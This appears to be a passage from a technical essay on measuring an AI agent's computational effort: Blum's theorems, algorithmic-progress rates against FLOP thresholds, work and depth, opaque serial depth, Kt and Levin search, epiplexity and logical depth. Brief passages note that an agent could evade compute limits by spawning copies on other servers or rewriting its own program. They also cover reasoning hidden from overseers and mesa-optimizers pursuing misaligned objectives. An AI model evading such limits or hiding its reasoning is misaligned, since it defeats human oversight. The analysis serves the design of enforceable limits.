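For many ordinary problems, there are ways around the theorem. When a program can quickly check a proposed answer, Levin's optimal search is at most a constant factor slower than any other program that solves the problem. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids the theorem by considering only provably correct programs. His algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest of these, apart from extra terms that can be very large in practice.

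Blum's axioms apply to the resources that a particular program uses on a particular input, and the speedup theorem doesn't change that amount. If the heating agent uses 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to compare 20 plans, that count is correct even if a better program could have done the same with half as many. The theorem is a problem only for a measure that compares the agent's computation with the minimum the task requires, because that minimum may not exist.

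According to the gap theorem, a related result, for any computable r there is a computable limit t such that every function computable within r(t(n)) is also computable within t(n), where each limit may be exceeded on finitely many inputs. We construct t by choosing each value so that none of the first few programs has a cost between t(n) and r(t(n)). A suitable value always exists because there are only finitely many programs to avoid at each input. Such limits are as contrived as Blum's functions, but they show that even a huge increase in an agent's allowance need not let it compute anything new.

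### How fast AI algorithms improve

Most practical problems are very different from Blum's functions, but researchers still keep finding faster ways to solve them. In AI, algorithmic progress usually means a fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, researchers say efficiency improves threefold a year.

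Ho and colleagues published an influential estimate of about that size in 2024. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses their figure of threefold a year to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, also from a 2024 study.

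*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether algorithms improve at a single rate. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold total gain over a decade. The newer study could account for about a 3,360-fold gain, and it found that the gain depends heavily on how much computation goes into training. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain the study attributes to hardware.

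Progress was also very uneven. At 2023 levels of computation, replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 350. An average yearly rate doesn't show such jumps, so a limit on FLOPs might stay equally strict for years and then suddenly become much looser.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets much higher figures by comparing models directly. It looks for models that match an earlier model's benchmark performance with less training computation than any previous model needed. The computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The paper considers this method quite unreliable because there were so few models to compare. Looking only at record-setting models probably raises the figures, and short intervals can distort them badly. If a new model needs a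 fifth of the computation that a similar model needed a month earlier, extrapolating to a full year gives an improvement by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The table converts the ten-year totals into average yearly rates and shows how much a fixed FLOP limit would loosen over three years if each rate continued.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Loosening over three years |
|---|---|---|
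| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | about 1.35 times | 2.5 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, total gain | about 2.25 times | 11 times |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 times | 27 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median of direct comparisons | about 10 times | 1,000 times |

The European Union's systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer three years from now could use 10²⁵ FLOPs to match a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ today. If they become ten times as efficient each year, the matched model would be one that takes 10²⁸ today. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, regulators would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs in the first case and 10²² in the second. The second figure is below the 10²³ FLOPs given in the European Commission's guidelines,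 though not in the law itself, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

A spending limit would loosen even faster, because chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the same money buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Combined with threefold annual progress in algorithms, the effective computation available for a fixed sum would grow 3.9 times a year, or about 59 times over three years.

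These rates describe training, but the strictness of a limit on the computation an agent uses to make a decision also depends on the agent's program. If the operator installs a more efficient model, the agent can search more thoroughly within the same limit. An agent that can rewrite its own program could make that improvement itself.

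## Total work and the longest chain of dependent steps

A count of the heating agent's operations doesn't show whether it performed them one after another or all at once. The agent took 50 seconds to write about its 20 plans in turn and 2.5 seconds to write about them all together, with the same number of FLOPs. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, describe this difference with two numbers. An algorithm's work, W, is the total number of operations it performs. Its serial depth, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. (Logical depth, despite the similar name, is a different quantity.)

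Suppose a program adds 16 numbers by keeping a running total. It does 15 additions, and each depends on the previous total, so the work and the depth are both 15. Another program adds the numbers in 8 pairs, then adds the 8 results in 4 pairs, and continues until one number is left. Its four levels contain 8, 4, 2 and 1 additions, so the work is still 15, but the depth is 4.

Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, showed in 1974 how work and depth limit the time a computation needs on p processors. If every operation takes one unit of time, a suitable schedule finishes in a time Tₚ such that

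$$\frac{W}{p} \;\le\; T_p \;\le\; D + \frac{W-D}{p} \;\le\; \frac{W}{p} + D.$$

The lower limit holds because p processors can do at most p operations per step. The upper limit comes from having the processors finish each level before they start the next. A level with m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up, and the rounding adds less than one step for each of the D levels. With 4 processors, the four levels of the sum take 2, 1, 1 and 1 steps, or 5 in total, which is below Brent's limit of 6.75. With 8 processors the sum takes 4 steps, and more processors can't make it faster.

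Brent ignored the time needed to fetch data and send messages between processors, so real machines can be much slower than his limit. Work and depth also depend on which algorithm is used for a task. Merge sort, for example, sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. If it merges one item at a time, its depth grows in proportion to the length of the list. With better ways of merging, its depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length, which is about 20 for a million items.

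### A thousand searches and one long chain

Suppose one agent runs 1,000 independent searches of 10⁹ steps each and keeps the best result. Another works through a single chain of 10¹² steps, each needing the result of the one before. Both do 10¹² steps of work, apart from the few needed to compare the searches, but the depth is about 10⁹ for the first agent and 10¹² for the second. The table shows how long each agent takes if each processor does a billion steps per second.

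| Processors | 1,000 searches | One chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes |

If an operator limits the agents to 10⁹ elapsed steps, the searching agent can complete all its searches with 1,000 processors, but the other agent completes only a thousandth of its chain. If the operator instead limits total work to 10⁹ steps, the searching agent can complete only one search, and the other agent again completes a thousandth of its chain.

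### Problems that resist parallel running

An agent could get around a limit on depth by replacing its long chain with a shallower algorithm, but for some problems this is probably impossible. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time. The class NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do all the work in turn. Most researchers believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

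The P-complete problems are the best candidates for problems in P that have no fast parallel method. A highly parallel procedure can translate any problem in P into any P-complete problem, so a fast parallel method for one of them would give a fast parallel method for everything in P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method evaluates the gates in order. The problem is known to be P-complete, but the claim that no parallel method is much faster depends on the unproved belief that NC and P differ.

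*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to an agent's prediction of its world. Rule 110 is a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete, so probably no general shortcut avoids simulating the steps in between.

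A more practical example comes from cryptography. If you start with 2 and repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on, and the tenth is 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can speed up the arithmetic within a squaring but can't start the next one early. In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed using such a chain, with a much larger number in place of 77, to lock a message for a chosen length of time.

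Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and they can replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without the factors, though it hasn't been proved that none exists. The conjecture that there is none is separate from the one about P and NC, because repeated squaring is not known to be P-complete.

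Even if both conjectures are true, a depth limit may restrain an agent less than they imply. Liu and colleagues point out that even when a problem is serial in the worst case, a parallel algorithm may solve most instances that arise in practice or give a useful approximate answer.

### One pass through a transformer

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes one bit from others. The number of gates corresponds to work, and the depth is the length of the longest path through them. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1.

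Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of the transformer's numbers, in bits, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of input tokens. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to levels of precision far beyond practical use. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody has proved, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations exactly in one pass. This limit applies to sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may still solve short systems.

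The theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. Once a transformer has written a token, its next pass can use that token, so written reasoning adds depth. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish the architecture, which has bounded depth, from a model that applies it repeatedly.

The serial scaling hypothesis states that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and physical simulation, requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. One piece of evidence is that a network controlling a simulated humanoid body did better with 8 layers of 256 units than with 4 layers of 4,096 units, even though the wider network would need roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic between its hidden layers.

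Other evidence separates depth from work less clearly. Liu and colleagues also cite programs that play the board game Hex better when they search more nodes, but a larger search can increase both depth and work. They consider it likely, but not proved, that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, partly because the task resembles the circuit value problem.

### Measuring hidden depth

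Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give a way to calculate a network's depth. They wanted to know how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing anything that a person could check. For a network with S parameters that computes the function f, they define

$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C} \text{Length}(P),$$

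where C is any circuit that computes f with a number of gates polynomial in S, and P is any path through it. Each gate combines at most two numbers. Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table could make the depth misleadingly small. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can interpret, such as one written token and the next.

The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of 4 units each and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

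1. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
2. In the second, each unit multiplies its 4 inputs by weights, adds the products in two levels and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 4.
3. The output unit multiplies its 4 inputs and adds the products in two levels, for a depth of 3.

The total depth is 9. The work is 8 + 32 + 7 = 47 operations.

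Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds 20. This is consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's constant depth, because a threshold gate can take any number of inputs in one step, while adding T numbers two at a time takes log₂ T levels.

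One pass of the heating agent's model plausibly has a depth of about 7,000, so 10,000 tokens form a chain of up to 70 million dependent operations. Writing about all 20 plans in parallel reduces the depth to 3.5 million and leaves the work at about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs.

Architecture can greatly change the hidden depth. If a model passes its internal state forward instead of writing tokens, each hidden step adds the depth of another pass. If it can store unreadable notes and build on them later, a bound based on its size and the length of its text no longer applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth, since their calculator gave 4,096 for one with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. This pattern may not be general, because *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a bound of 21,235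 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

DiffusionGemma, a variant of that 26-billion-parameter model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes forward both tokens and lists of numbers that people can't read directly. Its opaque serial depth is at most 608,016 (28.6 times the original model's figure) if those lists count as opaque, and at most 23,571 (1.1 times) if they count as interpretable. Engels and colleagues found that restricting the lists to the 8 most likely tokens at each position did not reduce performance on their benchmarks. This supports the lower figure, though many of those 8 tokens were hard to interpret.

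For measuring effort, total depth matters more than the depth of the part nobody can read, and on total depth the comparison between the two models reverses. A block contains 256 tokens, and the original model needs a separate pass for each, so its total depth can reach 256 × 21,235, or about 5.4 million. DiffusionGemma writes the block with a total depth of at most 608,016, about a ninth of that. Even this figure may overstate its useful serial computation. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a diffusion model built on a TC⁰ network can still solve only TC⁰ problems, however many revisions it makes. One condition is that the complexity of the output doesn't grow with the problem, so the theorem may not apply to long texts.

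### Longer reasoning or more attempts

An agent with a fixed number of tokens can write one long chain of reasoning, or make several shorter attempts and take a majority vote. Liu and colleagues report that longer chains consistently beat majority voting with the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the same advantage at matched compute for three families of openly available models (GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2).

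*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on tasks that require carrying out many steps correctly. At each turn, the researchers sampled enough short answers to use as many tokens in total as an average chain of thought. Voting on these answers helped only slightly and did much worse than reasoning step by step. The paper contrasts this result with earlier work on mathematics and common-sense questions, where voting was highly competitive.

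*Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that studies controlling for compute disagree about whether longer reasoning works better than parallel sampling. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the weakness of sequential sampling mainly to a lack of exploration. But in that study, "sequential" means that the model writes several complete solutions in turn and can see the earlier ones. It can get stuck on its first idea this way, whereas a single long chain may contain more of the steps the problem requires. Some of the disagreement probably arises because studies use the same name for different methods.

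Runs with the same number of tokens can also differ slightly in total work. With the network width assumed earlier for the heating agent's model, attention adds an average of about 15% to the arithmetic for one chain of 10,000 tokens, but less than 1% for 20 separate chains of 500. The extra arithmetic slightly favours the long chain, but it seems too small to explain large differences in performance.

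### Limiting work or limiting depth

A limit on depth restricts long dependent plans but allows a very wide search. In the heating-up game, the agent could win all ten prizes by reversing a hash. Suppose the hash has a 40-bit input and takes 1,000 dependent steps to compute. Trying every input takes about 10¹⁵ steps of work, but with enough processors the depth is only about 1,040, including 40 levels to combine the results. A depth limit of 10⁹ would not stop this. Majority voting is a poor test of such searches, because an agent that can check its answers needs only one attempt to succeed.

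A limit on total work restricts both wide searches and long chains of dependent steps, but it doesn't control how quickly the agent does the work. An agent allowed 10¹² steps might use them in 17 minutes on one processor or in one second on 1,000, which would leave an operator much less time to intervene. Blelloch and Maggs consider work the more important measure of cost in general, because the price of computing is roughly proportional to the number of processors multiplied by the time. They make an exception for tasks like weather forecasting, where a result is useless if it arrives after the weather it predicts.

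An operator can limit both work and depth by fixing the number of processors p and the number of elapsed steps T. The depth is then at most T and the work at most pT. With 1,000 processors and 10⁹ steps, the agent can complete the thousand searches but not the chain. No choice of p and T allows the chain but not the searches, because any machine with enough time to finish the chain can also run the searches one after another.

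These limits assume that the operator has counted all the processors. If the heating agent starts copies of itself on other servers, it can do more work in the same elapsed time. An advantage of measuring depth is that it includes a copy's steps if the agent waits for the copy's answer. But it also includes the engineer's ten minutes of thought if the agent waits for her reply.

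## Program length combined with running time

Work and depth both describe what happens while a program runs. We can also measure the program itself, by its length in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here |p| is the length of program p and U is a universal machine. The programs are self-delimiting: each one marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string.

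The choice of machine changes the complexity by at most a constant. We can run one machine's programs on another by putting an interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter is 5,000 bits long, any string's complexity is at most 5,000 bits higher on the second machine than on the first.

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few hundred more bits, we could extend it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with K above a million bits. The extended program would be less than 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. Running every short program to see what it prints doesn't work either, because some never halt and we can't always tell which.

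Program length is a poor measure of how much computation a program does. The exhaustive search for the 40-bit hash in the heating-up game takes about 10¹⁵ steps, but the program for it might be only 2,000 bits long. A program that looks up the answer in a complete table needs about 44 trillion bits but finishes almost immediately. A penalty on length therefore favours the exhaustive search.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the training algorithm are both short, so someone could describe the trained network in few bits by explaining how to produce it again. The length of that description would not reflect the huge amount of computation that the training took.

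### One bit for each doubling of time

In the 1970s Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes running time. The Levin cost of a string, or Kt, is

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{|p| + \log_2 t(p, x)\},$$

where t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to output x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, call the sum for one particular program its Kt-cost. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps has a Kt-cost of 100 + 40 = 140. If it runs about a thousand times longer, for 2⁵⁰ steps, the cost rises by only 10. At a billion steps per second, those 10 bits are the difference between 18 minutes and 13 days.

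Kt is computable, unlike K. A program that contains x and prints it gives an upper limit on Kt(x). We then need to test only the programs that could give a lower value, each for a limited time.

Kt describes an output, so it can be low even if the agent deliberated for a long time. The heating agent's final answer, for example, might be just "heat pump", which a tiny program can print immediately. Kt-cost describes a run, so to measure the agent's effort we need the Kt-cost of the program it actually ran.

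### Levin's universal search

The logarithm comes from a general method for solving any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding an input that produces a given hash. One version works in phases, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits from its beginning, for 2^(i − |p|) steps each.
2. If a program outputs an answer, check it. The time for the check comes out of that program's allowance.
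3. Stop if the answer is right. Otherwise, go on to the next phase.

Phase i gives each program p a 2^(−|p|) share of 2^i steps. Because the programs are self-delimiting, these shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. All the phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i + 1). A program that needs t steps, including the check, finishes in the first phase where its allowance reaches t. That phase is |p| + log₂ t, rounded up, so the search takes roughly 2 to the power of the program's Kt-cost in steps.

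The 100-bit program completes its 2⁴⁰ steps in phase 140, by which time the search may have taken almost 2¹⁴¹ steps. Adding one bit to the program would halve its share of the steps and double the search time. Doubling the program's running time would also double the search time, so Kt gives equal weight to an extra bit of length and a doubling of running time.

According to Hutter, if any program p solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^|p| times as long as p takes to run and have its answer checked. This factor stays the same however large the problem gets, which is why Blum's speedup theorem doesn't apply to these problems. The guarantee holds only for inputs that have a solution, since otherwise the search may never end. The method also doesn't help when checking is as slow as solving. For example, Hutter knew of no way to check a matrix product that was faster than the best known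 way to compute it.

Levin announced the theorem in a 1973 paper that did not describe the algorithm. In a historical account, Trakhtenbrot (1984), a computer scientist who had worked on the same problems in Novosibirsk, recalls that his group never learned of Levin's method and that one of its researchers later published a method of his own.

For a program of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studies whether the constant could grow polynomially instead of exponentially with program length.

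In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the constants have to be so large. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still manage to prove theorems, so they probably contain some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. It would have to use a very economical programming language, since every wasted bit doubles the search time. He calls this just a feeling, and leaves open the formal question of whether every algorithm for the hardest class of checkable problems can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs.

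Experience can also reduce the constant. Achille and Soatto (2025) prove in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that the most training data can speed up a universal solver is by a factor of 2^I, where I is the number of bits of information the data share with the solution. If the data supply 30 of the 100 bits, the search can become about a billion times faster. They also show that a solver that can check its answers doesn't need to learn if its running time isn't penalized, because it can succeed by brute force.

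### Other ways to combine length and time

AIXI weights programs by length alone. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which also gives slow programs less weight. A prior is the set of probabilities a predictor starts with before it sees any data. Filan and colleagues show that, apart from constant factors, Schmidhuber's prior gives a program of length |p| and running time t a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t. They propose a variant that uses 2^(−|p|)/t, which is 2 to the power of minus the Kt-cost.

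The two priors can rank programs differently. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes 2⁵⁰ steps, while another is 106 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps. Their Kt-costs are 150 and 146, so the variant gives the second program 16 times as much weight as the first. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which makes the totals 250 and 252, so it gives the first program 4 times as much weight as the second. Under the variant, all the strings that no program can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. Neither prior is practical to calculate, because no program can compute either in polynomial time.

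A simpler formula, |p| + λt, adds length and time directly, where λ is the number of bits added per step. At one bit per billion steps, running for 2⁴⁰ steps adds about 1,100 bits and running for 2⁵⁰ steps adds about 1.1 million. With Kt, extending a run from one trillion steps to two trillion adds only one bit. The plain sum therefore penalizes long computations much more heavily, but it requires choosing λ, which the theory does not determine.

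Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, measures a task's difficulty as the same logarithm of the number of steps needed to find a good enough policy, including the steps spent trying and verifying policies that fail. In one of his examples, dolphins and sea lions have to choose the board with fewer dots. An animal that always picks the left board would be right about half the time, so one correct choice is weak evidence of a good policy. He therefore adds a term to Kt for the number of repetitions needed to verify a policy with a given confidence.

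Difficulty in this sense is a property of the task, so an agent that already has the right policy can complete a very difficult task with little effort. Hernández-Orallo also warns that a single instance of a task has no useful difficulty of its own, because an agent can memorize the answer in a lookup table.

### Penalties on learned programs

Training selects one program out of many, so a penalty on program length or running time can affect whether the selected program searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The paper warns that this objective may differ from the training objective.

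"Risks from Learned Optimization" hypothesizes that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers and penalizing running time disfavours them. A list of every turn through one long, complicated maze takes many bits, while a general method for solving mazes may take few. Training that selects for short programs could therefore produce a system that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one. A penalty on running time instead favours working out useful rules during training, so that the trained system has less searching to do.

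Kt includes time, but in this example it behaves like a penalty on length. Suppose the maze has 1,000 junctions with two choices at each. The list of turns takes about 1,000 bits, and a program can print it in about 1,000 steps. Suppose a general maze solver takes 500 bits and a million steps. The table gives each program's score under four penalties, where a lower score is better.

| Penalty | Maze solver | List of turns |
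|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 500 | 1,000 |
| Kt-cost | 520 | 1,010 |
| Twice the length plus log₂ of time, as in Schmidhuber's prior | 1,020 | 2,010 |
| Length plus one bit per 1,000 steps | 1,500 | 1,001 |

Only the plain sum favours the list. Kt would favour it only if it were at most about 10 bits longer than the solver.

Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, though they call this speculative. Their argument is theoretical, and they say it is less clear how strongly real training methods select for search. Training usually improves a network by small changes, so it can miss a short search program if half-built versions of that program perform badly. Real networks are somewhat biased towards simple solutions, and a network that must answer in a fixed number of steps has an implicit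 time limit. Letting the network save intermediate results and return to them relaxes that limit, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to favour search.

### Description length under a time limit

Recent work on learning replaces the logarithm with a fixed time limit. Finzi and colleagues consider an observer trying to describe some random data X. The observer may use any program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. The best program minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the program itself and then the data with its help:

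$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The length of this program, |P*|, is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

Encrypted data can have low Kt but high time-bounded entropy. Suppose a cryptographic generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. A short program containing the generator and the seed can print those bits quickly, so their Kt might be a few thousand. Kt doesn't include the time needed to find that program, which could far exceed any feasible limit for an observer without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, their output has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy for observers limited to polynomial time, and almost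 no epiplexity.

In their experiments, Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs and measure time in FLOPs. Counting every bit of a network's weights can greatly overstate how much it has learned, so their simplest estimate adds up how far the network's prediction error, in bits, exceeds its final value on each training token. If training uses 100 million tokens and the error averages half a bit per token above its final value, the estimate is 50 million bits. A more rigorous method usually gives a lower figure, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

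Epiplexity would be hard to turn into a training penalty. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, the small group of examples that a network learns from at one time. Epiplexity measures how much structure an agent could find in the data within the time limit, not how much the agent has computed, since it doesn't count computation within that limit. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, contrasts it with rational inattention, an economic theory that limits the flow of information an agent can take in but not the agent's computation.

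### Kt and the five tests

Attribution is harder for Kt-cost than for a step count, because we also have to decide where the program ends and its input begins. The heating agent's 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits, while the logarithm of its 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs adds only 47 bits. If we treat the weights as input, nearly all of the Kt-cost disappears, although the agent does the same arithmetic.

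Kt is more stable across machines. A job that takes 10¹² steps on one machine and 10²⁴ on another has a time term of 40 bits on the first and 80 on the second. Changing machines also changes the program length by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the whole time term. Even 10³⁰ steps add only 100 bits, while an interpreter for the other machine may take thousands. Comparing runs of the same program on the same machine avoids this problem.

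On relevance, the length term can obscure differences in the amount of search. If a chess engine examines 120 million positions instead of 60 million, it plays better, but its Kt-cost rises by only 1 bit. Adding a one-megabyte book of stored opening moves would add 8 million bits, even though the engine would search less when it used the book.

An operator can easily calculate the Kt-cost of a known program from its file size and step count. Finding the Kt of an output is much harder, because Levin's search could take almost 2¹⁴¹ steps to find a program with a cost of 140.

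Kt-cost fails the resistance test in an unusual way, because an agent can reduce it by thinking more. An agent that replaces its list of turns with the maze solver lowers its Kt-cost from 1,010 to 520 but takes a thousand times as many steps.

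## Logical depth as evidence of the computation behind an output

An operator needs the program and a count of its steps to calculate the Kt-cost of a run, but often has only the output. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much computation an object shows signs of. As he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), if the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

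In its simplest form, the logical depth of x at significance level s is

$$\text{depth}_s(x) = \min_p \{t(p) : U(p) = x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\},$$

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x and t(p) is the running time of program p. We look at every program for x that is at most s bits longer than the shortest, and take the running time of the fastest.

Without s, depth would depend on the shortest program alone. Suppose that program takes 10¹⁵ steps, but another program for the same object is 3 bits longer and takes 10⁶. That 3-bit difference is very weak evidence that the long computation ever happened. With s set to 50, the faster program also counts. But if s is large enough to include a program that simply contains x and prints it, every object is shallow, because that program takes few steps.

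Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, prove that for some strings, raising s by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster with the string's length than any computable function. Giving the depth at several values of s is therefore safer.

Bennett's final definition replaces the condition on p with |p| ≤ K(p) + s, which limits how much p itself can be compressed. This matters when an object has many quick programs. Suppose the quickest programs for x are 60 bits longer than the shortest, but there are about a billion (2³⁰) of them. Random typing would produce one of them as often as it would produce a single program 30 bits longer than the shortest. At s = 50, the simple definition ignores them all, while the final one counts them. Bennett describes s as the number of bits of "ad-hoc assumptions" in any explanation that gives the object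 a quicker origin.

### Four objects

| Object | Program close to the shortest | Running time | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | a loop that prints 0 | about a million steps | shallow |
| A million coin flips | a copy of the flips | about a million steps | shallow |
| First million digits of pi | a formula for pi | up to about 10¹² steps for a simple method | moderate |
| DNA of a living thing | a simulation of its evolution, with the accidents as data | enormous | probably very deep |

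The digits of pi fit Bennett's description of a deep object as "superficially random but subtly redundant" (quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*, 2023), but they are less deep than they look. The running time of a simple program for pi grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, while that of more elaborate programs grows only slightly faster than the number of digits. The depth may therefore fall once s is large enough to cover the extra length of a faster program. It falls again when s reaches about 3.3 million bits, which is enough to store a million digits.

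Bennett argues that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history of life. Much of that history was accidental, so a program that reproduces it must include many random choices. If a short program had made all of these choices pseudorandomly, the resulting organisms would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth.

Evidence of a long history can also disappear. Bennett describes a simple cellular automaton whose depth rises steadily at first, but whose state becomes shallow again after an extremely long time because too little evidence of its history is left. The sun's turbulence probably soon destroys any record of where past sunspots were, although its mix of hydrogen and helium is evidence of its age.

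Sophistication is also low for both constant and random strings, but it is measured in bits instead of steps. It is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is a typical member. For the coin flips, that set is all strings of a million bits, which takes few bits to describe. The digits of pi have low sophistication too, because a short program specifies them exactly, however long it runs. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) finds that a closely related measure gives the same curve as depth if each running time is replaced by the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting. But a very short program can run for 10³⁰ steps, so this scale barely distinguishes the running times that matter for a real agent.

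### The slow-growth law

According to Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Suppose a program p prints x in a million steps and can't be compressed by more than 20 bits, and a process with a 500-bit description then turns x into y in another million steps.

1. Join p to the description of the process. The joined program prints y in a little over two million steps.
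2. Suppose a shorter program r prints the joined program. With a few more instructions to delete the description of the process, r would print p.
3. Since p can't be shortened by more than 20 bits, r can be shorter than the joined program by at most 20 + 500 bits plus the length of those instructions, or perhaps 600 bits in total.

So at s = 600, the depth of y is only about two million steps. If the process flips coins, we can add the flips to the joined program. The probability that some program describes the flips in 30 fewer bits is at most one in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so the process is very unlikely to produce a deep object by luck. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof of the law for infinite sequences.

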